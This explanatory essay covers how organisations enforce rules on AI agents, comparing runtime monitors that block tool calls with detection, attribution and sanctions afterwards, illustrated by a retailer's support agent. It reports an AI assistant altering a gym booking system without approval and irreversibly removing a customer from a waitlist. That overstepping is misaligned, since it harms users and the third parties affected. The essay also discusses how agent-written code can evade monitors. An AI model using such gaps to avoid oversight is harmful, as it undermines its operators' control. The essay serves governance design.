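# Prevention versus detection and accountability as enforcement strategies for AI agents

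## Two ways to make a software agent keep a rule

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task by taking actions as well as producing text. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and move data between systems, and they set rules for this work much as they would for staff. A company can enforce a rule in two ways. It can block a forbidden action before it takes effect, as a locked door does. Or it can let the agent act, check afterwards for breaches, and hold a person or an organisation accountable for them, as an audit backed by fines does.

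Technical work on agents tends to favour prevention. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) report that the industry has settled on checking each action at the moment of execution. This suits rules that forbid an action. But many business rules require one, such as deleting a file or notifying a customer by a certain hour, and a check that runs only when the agent acts can easily miss a failure to act.

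### How an agent acts, and where a check can sit

A language model on its own only produces text. To act outside the model, it produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool (such as a database query, an email function, or a command that deletes files) and supplies the details. The program around the model runs the tool and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to produce its next request.

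*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. The model chooses each step as it goes, so two runs of the same task may differ, and a run can take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands. This flexibility makes agents useful, but it also means that testing an agent before release cannot establish whether it will keep a rule in a given run.

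The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, passed on a press report about a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the period the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the removal.

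The easiest approach is to write the rule into the agent's instructions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that this only makes a breach less likely, because an instruction can't block the action if the model requests it anyway. A monitor can block the action because it is a separate component that sees each tool call before it runs and can allow or refuse it. Security texts call this a reference monitor. In the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built, the monitor reduces each call to who is acting, what the action is and what it acts on, then looks these up in a written policy to decide whether to allow the call. The call is refused if no rule covers it or if the monitor itself fails. The language model has no part in the decision, and the whole check took less than a hundredth of a second in preliminary measurements on a single machine.

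*AgentBouncer* (2026) applies the same idea one level further down, to the requests that a running tool makes to the operating system. It states the most important property, which is that an operation the monitor denies never takes effect. This makes it blocking, unlike software that watches events and reacts after they happen.

Blocking works only under certain conditions. *Agenra* (2026), which sets out a language for writing such policies, assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the agent cannot alter the monitor or the policy. Even then, the monitor can enforce only the rules written into the policy. An agent that writes and runs its own code might also find a way around the check, a problem that Kaptein and colleagues leave open. Some organisations also have nowhere to put a monitor. A company that rents an agent from an outside service may receive its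 logs but have no way to interrupt it, so it can enforce rules, including prohibitions, only by reading the logs afterwards.

### A retailer, a courier and three rules

Suppose that a retailer runs a support agent built on a vendor's model. On Monday at ten o'clock a support manager starts the agent, gives it a login to the customer database and asks it to trace a missing parcel. The courier needs the customer's details. At 10:20 the agent exports the customer's record by copying it into a transfer folder that the courier's system can read. At eleven the session ends, and the agent's process ends with it. Three of the retailer's rules apply:

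- Never send card numbers outside the company.
- Delete the exported copy within 24 hours.
- Tell the customer within 72 hours if the export goes wrong.

The rule about card numbers is a prohibition, which forbids an action. The other two are obligations, which require an action, usually by a deadline. Winsborough, Irwin and Yu, writing about human users of computer systems in *Obligations that Require and Affect Authorizations*, represent an obligation as a user, an action and the time interval in which the user must perform it. In that form, the retailer's deletion rule requires the support agent to delete the exported copy between 10:20 on Monday and 10:20 on Tuesday. In their own similar examples, private data must be deleted after one year, and an administrator must remove a departing employee's accounts within 24 hours. They add that a computer system can monitor whether a user fulfils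 an obligation but cannot ensure that the user does.

A monitor can instead sit between the agent and its tools. The agent's first export request contains the whole record, including the card number. The monitor blocks the call because it contains a card number and the folder is open to an outside company, so the number never leaves the retailer. The model receives the refusal as text and produces a second request with only the name, address and order number, which the monitor allows. The rule would have held even if the model had deliberately tried to send the card number, since the kind of monitor *Agenra* describes is meant to stop deliberate attempts too.

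The same monitor can't enforce the deletion rule, because it can only refuse calls the agent makes, and the agent breaks this rule by failing to make one. Even if the monitor refused every call after the export, the file would still be there. After eleven o'clock there are no more calls to inspect, because no process remains that could make one. The formal version of this limit goes back to the computer scientist Fred Schneider's account of what a monitor can enforce, and *VIGIL* (2026) applies it to agents' tool calls. The duty to tell the customer is even harder for a monitor to enforce. It arises only if something goes wrong, the fault may come to light on Tuesday or Wednesday, and somebody has to notice it before anybody can write to the customer.

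The retailer would probably try to make the monitor do more, for example by having it block the export. Then no copy would exist, so there would be no duty to delete it, but the parcel would stay lost. Kaptein and colleagues point out more generally that a policy engine that blocks every task has no violations but gets no work done.

Another method is a gate, which withholds a permission until an earlier obligation has been met. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of a shop's agent that tries to issue a refund before anyone has verified the returned goods. The monitor finds the verification on its list of unresolved obligations and refuses the refund, so the agent changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return. This works because the agent still has a refund to issue. The retailer could likewise refuse any second export until the first copy is deleted, which might work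 well for an agent that exports records all day. But Monday's session has no second export, so the gate would have nothing to block.

The retailer could also set its storage system to erase every file in the folder after 24 hours. Where possible, this may be the best way to enforce the deletion rule, but it works by taking the duty away from the agent. Winsborough and colleagues similarly distinguish actions that a system performs itself from actions that it can only expect of a user. A timer can erase only the copies that the system controls, and it cannot judge whether an export went wrong or explain the matter to the customer.

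Little is known about how often agents leave duties undone. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents on a benchmark that tests both whether the software works and whether it is secure. Among runs that produced working software, 56.92% of those with the model GLM-5.3 contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. In one run, the agent added a "remember me" login to a backup program and stopped once the functional tests passed. It had not added the check that rejects expired sessions, so an old login cookie kept working after it should have expired.

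These figures need some care because another language model assigned the labels, and Feng and colleagues count any missing safety step as an unfulfilled obligation, including a gap in code the agent wrote. That category is broader than missed deadlines, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a support desk. They still suggest that better blocking would not eliminate omissions, since a guard that caught every forbidden action in those runs would have missed a large share of the unsafe runs.

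### Finding the breach and making someone answer

So for the two duties, the retailer has to rely at least partly on what happens after a failure. Several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech need separate meanings here, because each concerns a different question.

| Term | Meaning | Question it answers | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A monitor refuses an action before it takes effect | Can this act happen? | The card number stays inside the company |
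| Detection | Establishing, from records or effects, that a breach occurred | Did a breach occur? | A check on Tuesday at 10:20 finds the file still in the folder |
| Attribution | Tracing a breach to the person or organisation that must answer for it | Whose failure was it? | Records show whose session created the file, and who had the duty to see it deleted |
| Sanction | A consequence, imposed because of a breach, that leaves its target worse off than if the breach had not happened | What does the breach cost, and whom? | The retailer pays a fine, or the manager loses permission to start agents |
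| Accountability | The arrangement that makes it possible to detect, attribute and sanction breaches | Does anyone stand to lose by a breach? | Somebody has reason to make sure that the file goes |

Accountability needs all of its parts. A perfect log of who started which session is no help if nobody looks in the folder. If the retailer does find the file but five managers share one login, it knows that a breach occurred but not who must answer for it. A sanction must also leave the manager worse off than keeping the rule would have. Ordering the manager to delete the file on Wednesday is therefore only a correction, since it brings about late what the rule already required.

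Software can do part of this. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues handles a rule under which an agent may install a program on a company machine provided that it notifies the head of information security. The monitor permits the installation, sends the agent the duty to notify along with the result, records a deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes without a notification. Joshi and colleagues know of no production engine that does this, and two widely used policy languages, Rego and Cedar, have no construct for obligations. The alarm only detects the missed notification, and the organisation, a court or a regulator decides what consequences follow and for whom.

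A sanction also comes too late for a copy that has already stayed in the folder past its deadline. It enforces the rule only if someone foresees the sanction and takes care beforehand. It is easy to picture a manager or a company doing this, but much harder to picture the agent itself doing it.

### The operator, the deploying organisation and the developer

Three parties in the example might have to answer for the undeleted file. The support manager is the operator, the person or team that gives a running agent its task and credentials. The retailer is the deploying organisation, which puts the agent into service for its own purposes; EU law calls it the deployer. The vendor is the developer, the company that makes the model or the agent software. One company can have two of these roles, as the retailer would if it wrote its own agent software around the vendor's model.

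Official documents divide the parties differently. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, addresses developers, vendors and operators, and assigns continuous monitoring and auditing to operators. Some vendors use "operator" for the deploying organisation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers more parties, from model developers through the providers of agent systems and tools to the deploying organisation and its end users. Under this framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do. The retailer and its manager are therefore both accountable, but the framework doesn't divide responsibility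 between them. IMDA advises the retailer to set the vendor's share of the obligations by contract.

Any of the three could have changed the outcome. The manager could have looked in the folder on Tuesday morning. The retailer could have set the timer or made the check part of somebody's job. The vendor could have trained the model to clean up temporary copies before it finishes, or to give the manager a list of unfinished duties. Each can also blame the other two, and in a large company the blame starts among its own teams. Joshi and colleagues relay an account from financial services in which the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy, so when someone challenges a decision, no team can reconstruct who authorised it.

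The retailer therefore has to decide which of its rules to give to a monitor and which to leave to detection and consequences. It also has to work out who answers when the agent fails, meaning both who ought to bear the consequence and who must by law. It has to settle these questions together, because a penalty gets files deleted only if it falls on someone who can delete them or change the agent so that it deletes them.

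## What blocking can enforce, and why duties to act escape it

The retailer can decide which rules to give its monitor by using a distinction from the theory of concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. "Safety" in this sense is unrelated to AI safety, and a rule about file names can be a safety property. The retailer's prohibition is a safety property. Its duties are harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether they have a deadline.

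### Safety and liveness properties

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. The card-number rule, for example, corresponds to the set of runs in which no card number leaves the company.

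A property P is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the breach. Let σ be a run, σᵢ its first i states and β an infinite continuation. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

The card-number rule has this form. Once the number reaches a folder that the courier can read, the rule is broken, and no later step can undo the breach. An auditor can establish the breach from the record up to that moment alone.

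For liveness, let α be any finite opening part of a run. P is a liveness property if:

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

A requirement like "eventually delete the copy" can still be met, whatever has happened so far. A copy that has sat in the folder for a year could still be deleted tomorrow.

Many practical rules combine a ban with a duty. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so in principle anyone can separate the two parts. Suppose the retailer's rule were "only the courier may read the copy until the agent deletes it, and the agent must delete it". A monitor could enforce the ban by refusing access to everyone but the courier, but the retailer would need another way to ensure the deletion.

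### What a monitor can achieve by halting a program

Fifteen years later, Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a program's steps, and stops the program when the next step would break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Reference monitors, firewalls and most of the enforcement built into operating systems work this way.

The monitor sees only a single run, so the rule must be one that a single run can keep or break. The monitor has no information about the future, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can never let a run reach a point that is acceptable only if something else follows. Because the monitor has to intervene at a particular step, every breach must be detectable within a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

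Such a monitor can still enforce rules about sequences of actions. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to store only whether a read has occurred. It allows everything before the first read, and afterwards it stops the program if it tries to send. This matters for agents because a database lookup and an email may each be harmless alone but together leak customer data.

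Another of his examples comes closer to a duty to act. A customer pays for a service, and the rule is that the seller must then do nothing except provide it. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything else, but the program can halt after taking the money without breaking the rule. The customer would want a rule that payment guarantees service, but that rule is not a safety property, and no monitor of this kind can enforce it.

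Agent monitors usually refuse a tool call and let the agent continue. Schneider considered this variation, in which the monitor notifies the program and the program substitutes another step, and found that it lets a monitor enforce no more rules than it could by ending the program. The agent may do the right thing after a refusal, but the monitor cannot make it do so.

Some prohibitions also fall outside the class. Suppose the retailer instead required that nobody outside the company learn anything about the card number. A single run cannot show whether the agent complied, because whether a message reveals something about the number depends on what the agent would have written if the number had been different. According to Schneider, monitors described as preventing such leaks really enforce a stricter rule that also excludes them. For instance, the retailer could block all outgoing messages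 once the agent has read a record containing a card number, but this would also block some harmless messages.

### Card numbers, an undeleted copy and the clock

The rule "Never send card numbers outside the company" meets all of Schneider's conditions. The breach is a tool call, the monitor sees the call before it runs, and an agent that stops early has not broken the rule. The remaining difficulty, as Schneider points out, is that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and whoever writes the policy has to identify them all. The support agent might put a card number in an email, a web form or a ticket that the courier can open, and it could also write the digits out as words.

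A monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce the rule "eventually delete the copy", which sets no deadline. Once the monitor allows an export, the run is acceptable only if a deletion follows, and the monitor cannot make that happen. It can rule out a breach only by refusing every export, the useless solution the retailer has already considered.

Detection can't prove a breach of this version of the rule either, because the rule sets no deadline. However long a record runs without a deletion, the deletion might still come the next day. Even the end of the session at eleven o'clock doesn't prove a breach, since the manager could start the agent again on Thursday. A record can only prove that the agent complied, by showing that the deletion took place. Xu and Fong (2012), in *The Specification and Compilation of Obligation Policies for Program Monitoring*, call a requirement a "guarantee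 property" when a finite record can show that it was fulfilled.

The deadline in "Delete the copy within 24 hours" turns the duty into a safety property. If the file is still in the folder just after 10:20 on Tuesday, the record shows a breach that no later deletion can undo. The retailer can therefore detect a failure, but a monitor still cannot prevent one. Schneider recognised this problem in a rule that nobody may have to wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. That rule is also a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it can only stop the program, and time keeps passing.

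Schneider adds that the same rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds, because a stopped program takes no more steps. The retailer could require the agent to delete the copy within its next ten tool calls. If the agent makes nine calls without deleting it, the monitor refuses any tenth call except the deletion. This works if the agent has more work to do, but an agent that stops after three calls complies with the new rule without deleting the copy.

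Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general test. They divide events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe. A tool call is normally controllable, while a clock tick is only observable. One of their examples is a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. After a request and three ticks, the rule is still satisfied. A fourth tick without a delivery breaks it, and the monitor can only record the breach because it cannot prevent the tick.

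In their version of the theory, a rule is enforceable only if no observable-only event can break it. The retailer can apply this test by finding the event that completes the breach and asking whether the monitor could have refused it. For the card-number rule, that event is a call that sends the number. For the deletion rule, it is the clock passing 10:20 on Tuesday, and for the duty to tell the customer, it is the clock passing the 72-hour deadline.

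A monitor can sometimes enforce a rule even if the rule depends on clocks and events outside its control. Basin and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure. It controls neither the failure nor the clock, but only a login would break the rule, and the monitor can block logins. The retailer could similarly ban exports to the courier for a day after one goes wrong, provided that information about the fault reaches the monitor.

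### When a duty can become a condition of acting

Breaux, Antón, Karat and Karat found a similar boundary by studying organisations. *Enforceability vs. Accountability in Electronic Policies* (2005) examines American laws, security standards and the security policies of three large organisations. The policy they studied most closely required staff to classify people and resources, notify colleagues of security events, review permissions and document decisions. They asked which of these duties a computer system could enforce.

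They distinguish enforceable policies, for which some mechanism constrains or compels an action beforehand, from accountable policies, for which a mechanism only determines whether the person complied. An obligation is enforceable if it meets two conditions:

- Meeting the obligation is a condition of some permission.
- Performing the action that the permission covers is the only way to break the obligation.

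One example is a duty to classify documents by level of confidentiality before sharing them. The system can enforce this duty just by blocking employees from sharing any document that has not been classified, because an employee who never shares such a document has not broken the rule.

The retailer's deletion rule fails this test. The retailer could make deletion a condition of the next export, which would satisfy the first requirement. But the agent can also break the rule without making another export, by letting Tuesday morning pass. The duty to tell the customer fails for the same reason, so both duties are accountable at most.

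The criterion also suggests how the retailer might rewrite its rule. It could require the agent to set an expiry time of at most 24 hours on a copy before exporting anything. The agent could then break the rule only by exporting without an expiry time, so a monitor could enforce it by blocking the export. The new rule still relies on the storage system to delete the copy on time, and it doesn't help with the duty to tell the customer.

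What blocking can enforce also depends on the available technology. Breaux and colleagues describe a limit on how much disk space a user may fill. Some file systems track the user's consumption and refuse any write that would exceed the limit. Others cannot link consumption to the decision to allow a write, so the organisation has to notice the excess afterwards and withdraw the user's permission to write. Breaux and colleagues suggest that a record of such failures can justify buying technology that enforces the limit in advance. The retailer's failures might likewise justify the cost of storage with expiry times.

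### Gates on later actions

A gate can be useful without meeting both of those conditions, because it can put pressure on an agent to perform a duty even if the agent has other ways to break the duty. Xu and Fong built a language for writing policies of this kind, which can include a trigger, an obligation, a time window and a penalty or reward that affects later access. A checker determines whether a monitor can enforce the policy, and a compiler produces the monitor.

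In one of their cases, a software developer who checks out a file for editing must eventually check it back in. Their formula requires this and forbids any other check-out in the meantime. A halting monitor can enforce only the ban. The ban gives a developer who needs another file a good reason to return the first one, but it doesn't stop a developer who goes on holiday from keeping the file indefinitely.

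In a stricter example, an application must log every access to a document. If its next step after an access is not a log entry, it can never again ask the user for permission to open critical documents. The monitor sets permissions according to what the application did, so it does not need to predict whether the application will comply.

Xu and Fong argue that people found this way to deal with unenforceable duties long ago. They write that "return the book eventually" is not enforceable, but "return it within three weeks or pay a dollar a day" is. This is true only in a limited sense, because the library can enforce only the choice between returning the book and paying, and the book may never come back. Similarly, the retailer's monitor could guarantee that an agent loses its right to export after it misses a deletion, but the customer's address would still be in the folder.

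The retailer has some choice about where to place the gate. Monday's session contains no second export to block, but the retailer will probably run the agent again. Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy engine that reads logs after the fact and passes its findings to the checks that run before an agent starts a new task. The retailer could use this to refuse to start any support agent while an overdue copy remains. The manager would then have a strong reason to delete the copy, but other customers would wait for help in the meantime.

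The retailer could instead put the gate at the end of the task, so that the agent cannot report the parcel as traced until it has deleted the copy. This might work well if the courier has collected the details by eleven o'clock. If the courier needs the copy until the evening, the agent would have to stay active just to delete it. And if the session crashes or runs out of time, it ends without the agent making a request that the monitor could block.

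### A monitor that performs the duty itself

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop or refuse actions, not to those that can also add actions. According to *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Bauer and colleagues extended Schneider's work to mechanisms that can both suppress and cause events. If the retailer's monitor can delete the copy itself, it can prevent a violation by doing so before the deadline, even though it cannot stop time from passing.

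Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, developed a monitor of this kind, which they call an enforcer. It interacts with the system in three ways. Before an action that the enforcer can suppress, the system requests its permission. After other actions, the system reports them, and the enforcer can order a corrective action. Before each tick of the clock, the enforcer can issue a command even if nothing else is happening.

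They illustrate this with the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. In their formal version, whenever a user u requests the deletion of an item d in category c, the deletion must follow within 30 days:

always: deletion_request(c, d, u) → within [0, 30] days: delete(c, d, u)

The enforcer can only observe the request, but it can cause the deletion. In one of the paper's examples, a request arrives on day 10, and the next event in the system's log is on day 50. A monitor that only reacts to events would miss the deadline on day 40. The enforcer tracks the deadline itself and orders the deletion in time. The retailer needs the same kind of enforcer after eleven o'clock on Monday, because the agent has made its last call by then.

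The enforcer is more selective than a timer that empties the folder every day, because it can respond to what the agent has already done and to conditions in the rule. Ideally it is also "transparent", meaning that it doesn't intervene if the system is already complying. If the agent deletes the copy on Monday afternoon, the enforcer does nothing on Tuesday.

The guarantee holds only if the enforcer receives events in the right order and works fast enough. Hublet, Lima and colleagues define fast enough to mean that the time between clock ticks is longer than the sum of the system's processing time, the enforcer's processing time, and twice the time a message takes between them. This should be easy for a duty that runs for 24 hours, but it could matter for one that runs for a fraction of a second. In a case study on core GDPR provisions, their tool enforced all the policies in real time with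 modest overhead. A later tool, EnfGuard, supports a richer policy language, including rules that depend on totals or counts. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) reports that it enforced realistic policies on a set of six benchmarks without special adaptation.

These results show that software can enforce a duty in advance, but only a duty that software can carry out. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) explain in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* that an enforcer can cause a deletion only if the system provides an interface for deleting that item. The system must also report every relevant action accurately. The retailer could meet these requirements for its own transfer folder, but not for a copy on the courier's computers or one that the agent made somewhere the enforcer doesn't know about.

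The formal rule may also differ in meaning from the legal one, in which case an enforcer could execute it correctly and still delete the wrong files. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić say that legal experts have to judge whether the two match, but their preliminary case study did not involve any. When they started from an existing formal version of the GDPR, they found a number of inaccuracies in it.

Where the duty is to tell the customer, an enforcer could send a standard notice whenever someone records a failed export. That might be enough for simple faults, but someone would still need to notice and explain the others. If the retailer gave those tasks to another AI agent, that agent might also fail to act.

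### Refusing actions that create impossible duties

Before a monitor allows an action that creates a duty, it can also make sure that somebody will be able to perform that duty. As Xu and Fong explain, Irwin and colleagues proposed that where a system cannot enforce obligations, it should at least ensure that people have the permissions they need to fulfil them. It is then reasonable to hold a person accountable for failing to fulfil an obligation, assuming that everyone else has behaved properly.

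In the retailer's case, the agent's login might expire when the session ends at eleven, while the duty to delete the file runs until Tuesday morning. A monitor that checked for this gap in advance could refuse the export until the manager named someone with permission to delete the file throughout that period. Otherwise, the company could be left with a file that everyone agrees should be deleted but nobody has permission to delete.

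The monitor would have to keep checking permission changes after the export, because an administrator who withdraws the manager's permissions on Monday evening would make the duty impossible again. This check also secures only the manager's ability to act. A manager with every necessary permission can still forget, though the retailer will then find it easier to establish whose failure it was.

### Runtime policies for AI agents

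The work on AI agents has mostly taken up the part of the theory that concerns prohibitions and gates. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that the monitor evaluates before each step:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action. The full function can also use the agent's history, which makes it possible to allow emails in general but block one sent after the agent has viewed confidential records.

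If several policies apply, the monitor combines their results into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them, which is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)… for policies π₁, π₂ and so on. For example, policies that return 0.2 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.6. The organisation sets the thresholds that determine whether the monitor allows the action, pauses it (for instance, to ask a person for approval) or blocks it. Kaptein and colleagues concede that current systems use these numbers as rough measures of severity, because nobody has enough data to check them against actual rates of violation.

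The function needs a proposed action, s*, but an agent that fails in a duty to delete a file proposes none. Kaptein and colleagues give eight sample policies, and none of them requires an action by a deadline. Most restrict what an agent may do or when it may run. Two are gates of the kind that Breaux and colleagues would class as enforceable. One requires an agent to run a check for personal data before it handles any, and the other requires a high-risk agent to have human approval before it takes an action outside the organisation. An agent can break either rule only by taking the later action without the earlier step.

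They distinguish two ways to run such policies. In prospective mode, the monitor evaluates each action before it happens. In retrospective mode, it checks the logs afterwards, which they treat as a fallback for organisations that cannot intercept an agent's actions. This ranking makes sense for prohibitions, but when a duty has a deadline, reading the record after the deadline is often the only way to establish a breach. Even an organisation with excellent interception would therefore need retrospective mode.

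Code that an agent writes and runs for itself can weaken both modes, because actions that get around the monitor may never reach the logs either. Kaptein and colleagues add that a single step that runs a script can hide many actions from a monitor that sees only the step. They therefore recommend restricting code execution or confining it at the infrastructure level, since the policy cannot guarantee that the monitor sees everything. They also assume that agents do not plan around the monitor, an assumption they call fragile.

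Their paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments, so it provides no evidence about how often such a monitor would catch real violations. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that makes a policy engine of this kind. Neither fact undermines the formal argument, which readers can check for themselves.

Some monitors for agents check a related prohibition instead of the duty itself. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) translates several GDPR principles into conditions on an agent's record of events. For the right to erasure, the condition is that after an erasure event for a person, no later event may disclose that person's data. This is a safety property, and a monitor can check it one event at a time. But an agent can satisfy it without deleting the data, as long as it never discloses the data again. The version by Hublet, Lima and colleagues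 requires the deletion itself. A company that relied on the weaker condition could pass the check while accumulating data it should have deleted.

### Which norms suit a check at runtime

Organisations have many more rules than these, many of which come from broad standards on risk management and accountability. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026), which builds partly on Schneider's work, offers six criteria for deciding which rules a monitor should enforce while an agent is running. The table applies these criteria to the retailer's rules.

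| Koch's criterion | Never send card numbers | Delete the copy within 24 hours | Tell the customer within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the control act before the harm? | Yes, disclosure is immediate | Yes, though the risk builds up over time | Yes, though late notice may still help |
| Can the monitor see what it needs before the action? | Yes, in the export call | No, because the breach involves no action | No, and the fault may surface days later |
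| Is the rule precise? | Mostly, since card numbers have a known format | Yes | No, someone must decide what counts as going wrong |
| Does it need human judgement? | Little | Little | A good deal |
| Is a mistake reversible? | No | Partly, if nobody has misused the copy | Partly |
| Is the evidence clear? | Yes, the log shows the call | Yes, the folder shows the file | Only if someone recorded the fault |

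Koch regards a rule as a strong candidate for runtime enforcement only if the monitor can observe the relevant event before it happens. The deletion rule does well on precision, judgement and evidence, but blocking cannot enforce it because there is no such event. A company that simply counted favourable answers on the rubric might wrongly assign the rule to the monitor.

Koch tests the method on an imaginary purchasing agent. Runtime checks suit the rule that only approved vendors may receive orders and the requirement that a human approve purchases above 5,000 euros. They don't suit the requirement that the ranking of suppliers be fair and open to challenge, because it involves too much judgement. The requirement closest to a duty is that every action that changes something must leave a record that others can trace and replay. Koch assigns this partly to the runtime system, which must create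 the record, and partly to later review. The example includes no duty that falls due after the agent has finished. Koch presents the method as a proposal that still needs testing on real deployments.

The method does let the retailer put its deletion rule elsewhere. Koch separates controls that an organisation builds into a system's design from those that operate at runtime and those that provide assurance afterwards, such as audits and incident reviews. Expiry times on the transfer folder are a design control, and a check on Tuesday at 10:20 is an assurance control that covers the copies the expiry times miss. For every control, Koch requires the organisation to specify what evidence the control will produce and which person or team is accountable for it.

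## The case for accountability, first made for people and institutions

The retailer's Tuesday check gets future copies deleted only if someone wants to avoid having to explain another one. The argument that this kind of pressure can enforce a rule comes from privacy and computer security researchers in the 2000s, who had employers, credit bureaus, doctors and burglars in mind. They were thinking mainly of prohibitions, because they wanted to stop people from misusing information and had concluded that passwords and encryption could no longer do this alone.

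### Three premises and the case of Alice

*Information Accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, 2008) made the case for accountability across the web as a whole. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, was one of its six authors.

The case for accountability starts from the premise that nobody can contain information any longer, because storing, copying and combining it has become so easy. Guarding one copy of a fact achieves little if the same fact is public elsewhere, or if software can infer it from other public facts. Asking people for consent in advance doesn't solve the problem either. P3P, a web standard of the time, let users make a privacy choice about every request for their data, but the number of choices would have overwhelmed them, especially if those choices had to cover all possible future uses.

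Music shops had a similar experience with digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts what a buyer can do with a purchased file. In 2007 Apple began to sell tracks without DRM at a higher price, with the buyer's name inside the file. The buyer could copy the music freely, but any copy that spread online would carry that name.

This premise is strongest for information that many parties already hold. The retailer's card numbers are in one database, and a monitor that covers every export can contain them fairly well. But once the courier has the customer's address, the retailer no longer controls what happens to that copy.

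Weitzner and colleagues also argue that harm usually comes from the misuse of information, not from access to it. In their example, Alice has a three-year-old child with a severe chronic illness. She buys books about the illness online, searches the web and joins support groups for parents. She then applies for a job and the employer turns her down. She suspects that a background check traced her reading and marked her as someone whose family would have high health costs.

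Weitzner and colleagues think the employer's decision is what matters, because it harmed Alice and may have been illegal however the employer learned about the child. A policy built on secrecy would focus instead on the source of the leak, perhaps the bookseller, the search company or the chat service, and might even put the blame on Alice for not studying their privacy policies. Alice may also want other parents to know of her interest, and if she can protect herself only by hiding it, she loses the support group.

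The example is persuasive about the job, but it doesn't show that access is harmless. Weitzner and colleagues warn that people who fear constant watching may avoid controversial reading or certain company. Believing that they are being watched is enough to cause this harm, even if nobody misuses the information. Alice also only suspects misuse. Unless the employer must disclose what it relied on, she cannot prove it, and a law against misuse does her little good.

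The last premise concerns why people obey rules. Society enforces few of its rules perfectly or automatically, yet most people follow most of them most of the time. Weitzner and colleagues argue that this is because social arrangements often make it easier to follow a rule than to break it, and because people know they may face consequences if they break one. The article's conclusion relies on the second explanation.

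The two explanations differ in what a person must know and care about in order to comply. If the retailer's system shows the manager a list of leftover files at the end of each shift, with a delete button, the manager may delete them without fearing anything. A manager who deletes them because of Tuesday's audit has to know about the audit and care about its result. Weitzner and colleagues do not estimate how much compliance comes from each source. The split matters for AI agents because a delete button might help a program as much as a person, but an audit can deter only a program that takes the audit and its result into account.

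### Records, a shared language and tools for reasoning

Weitzner and colleagues name three technical requirements for this kind of accountability. First, every system that handles the data must keep a "policy-aware" log of events that bear on whether someone followed the rules. Second, systems need a common language for describing rules, so that an auditor can assess records from many organisations together. Third, people need reasoning tools to work out, for example, whether a particular use of data is allowed, given where the data came from.

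An ordinary log at the retailer might show only that the support agent copied a file at 10:20. A policy-aware log would also record that the agent made the copy to trace a parcel and that the copy had to be deleted within 24 hours. If the courier's system used the same terms, an auditor could use a reasoning tool to check whether the courier was allowed to use the customer's address for advertising. The shared language need not be perfect. Weitzner and colleagues expect communities to develop overlapping vocabularies gradually, much as societies cope with laws that partly contradict each other.

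They suggest placing "accountability appliances" in front of data sources to mediate access, record transfers and explain their reasoning to people. Such an appliance would sit roughly where an agent's monitor sits, so one component could probably both block forbidden data exports and produce the evidence for later checks.

Practice has lagged behind the proposal. In a paper for the 2026 Financial Cryptography conference, Wu and Konstantinidis regard compliance auditing as a research gap. They report that organisations log data use, but that authorities typically audit the logs by hand. A retailer whose agents run thousands of sessions a day could therefore keep excellent logs but produce too many for anyone to read.

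### Four grounds for not relying on prevention alone

Three of the same authors later made a more modest claim. *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life* (Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, 2011) presents accountability as a complement to prevention and describes four kinds of situation in which prevention alone is inadequate.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a use of data is proper until after access. For example, whether a law-enforcement officer needs a warrant to tap a data stream depends on the nationalities of the sender and receiver, which only the data reveal. A system that required proof of entitlement first would prevent the officer from finding out. Feigenbaum and colleagues prefer temporary access with a check afterwards, but by then the officer may have read messages that the law protects.

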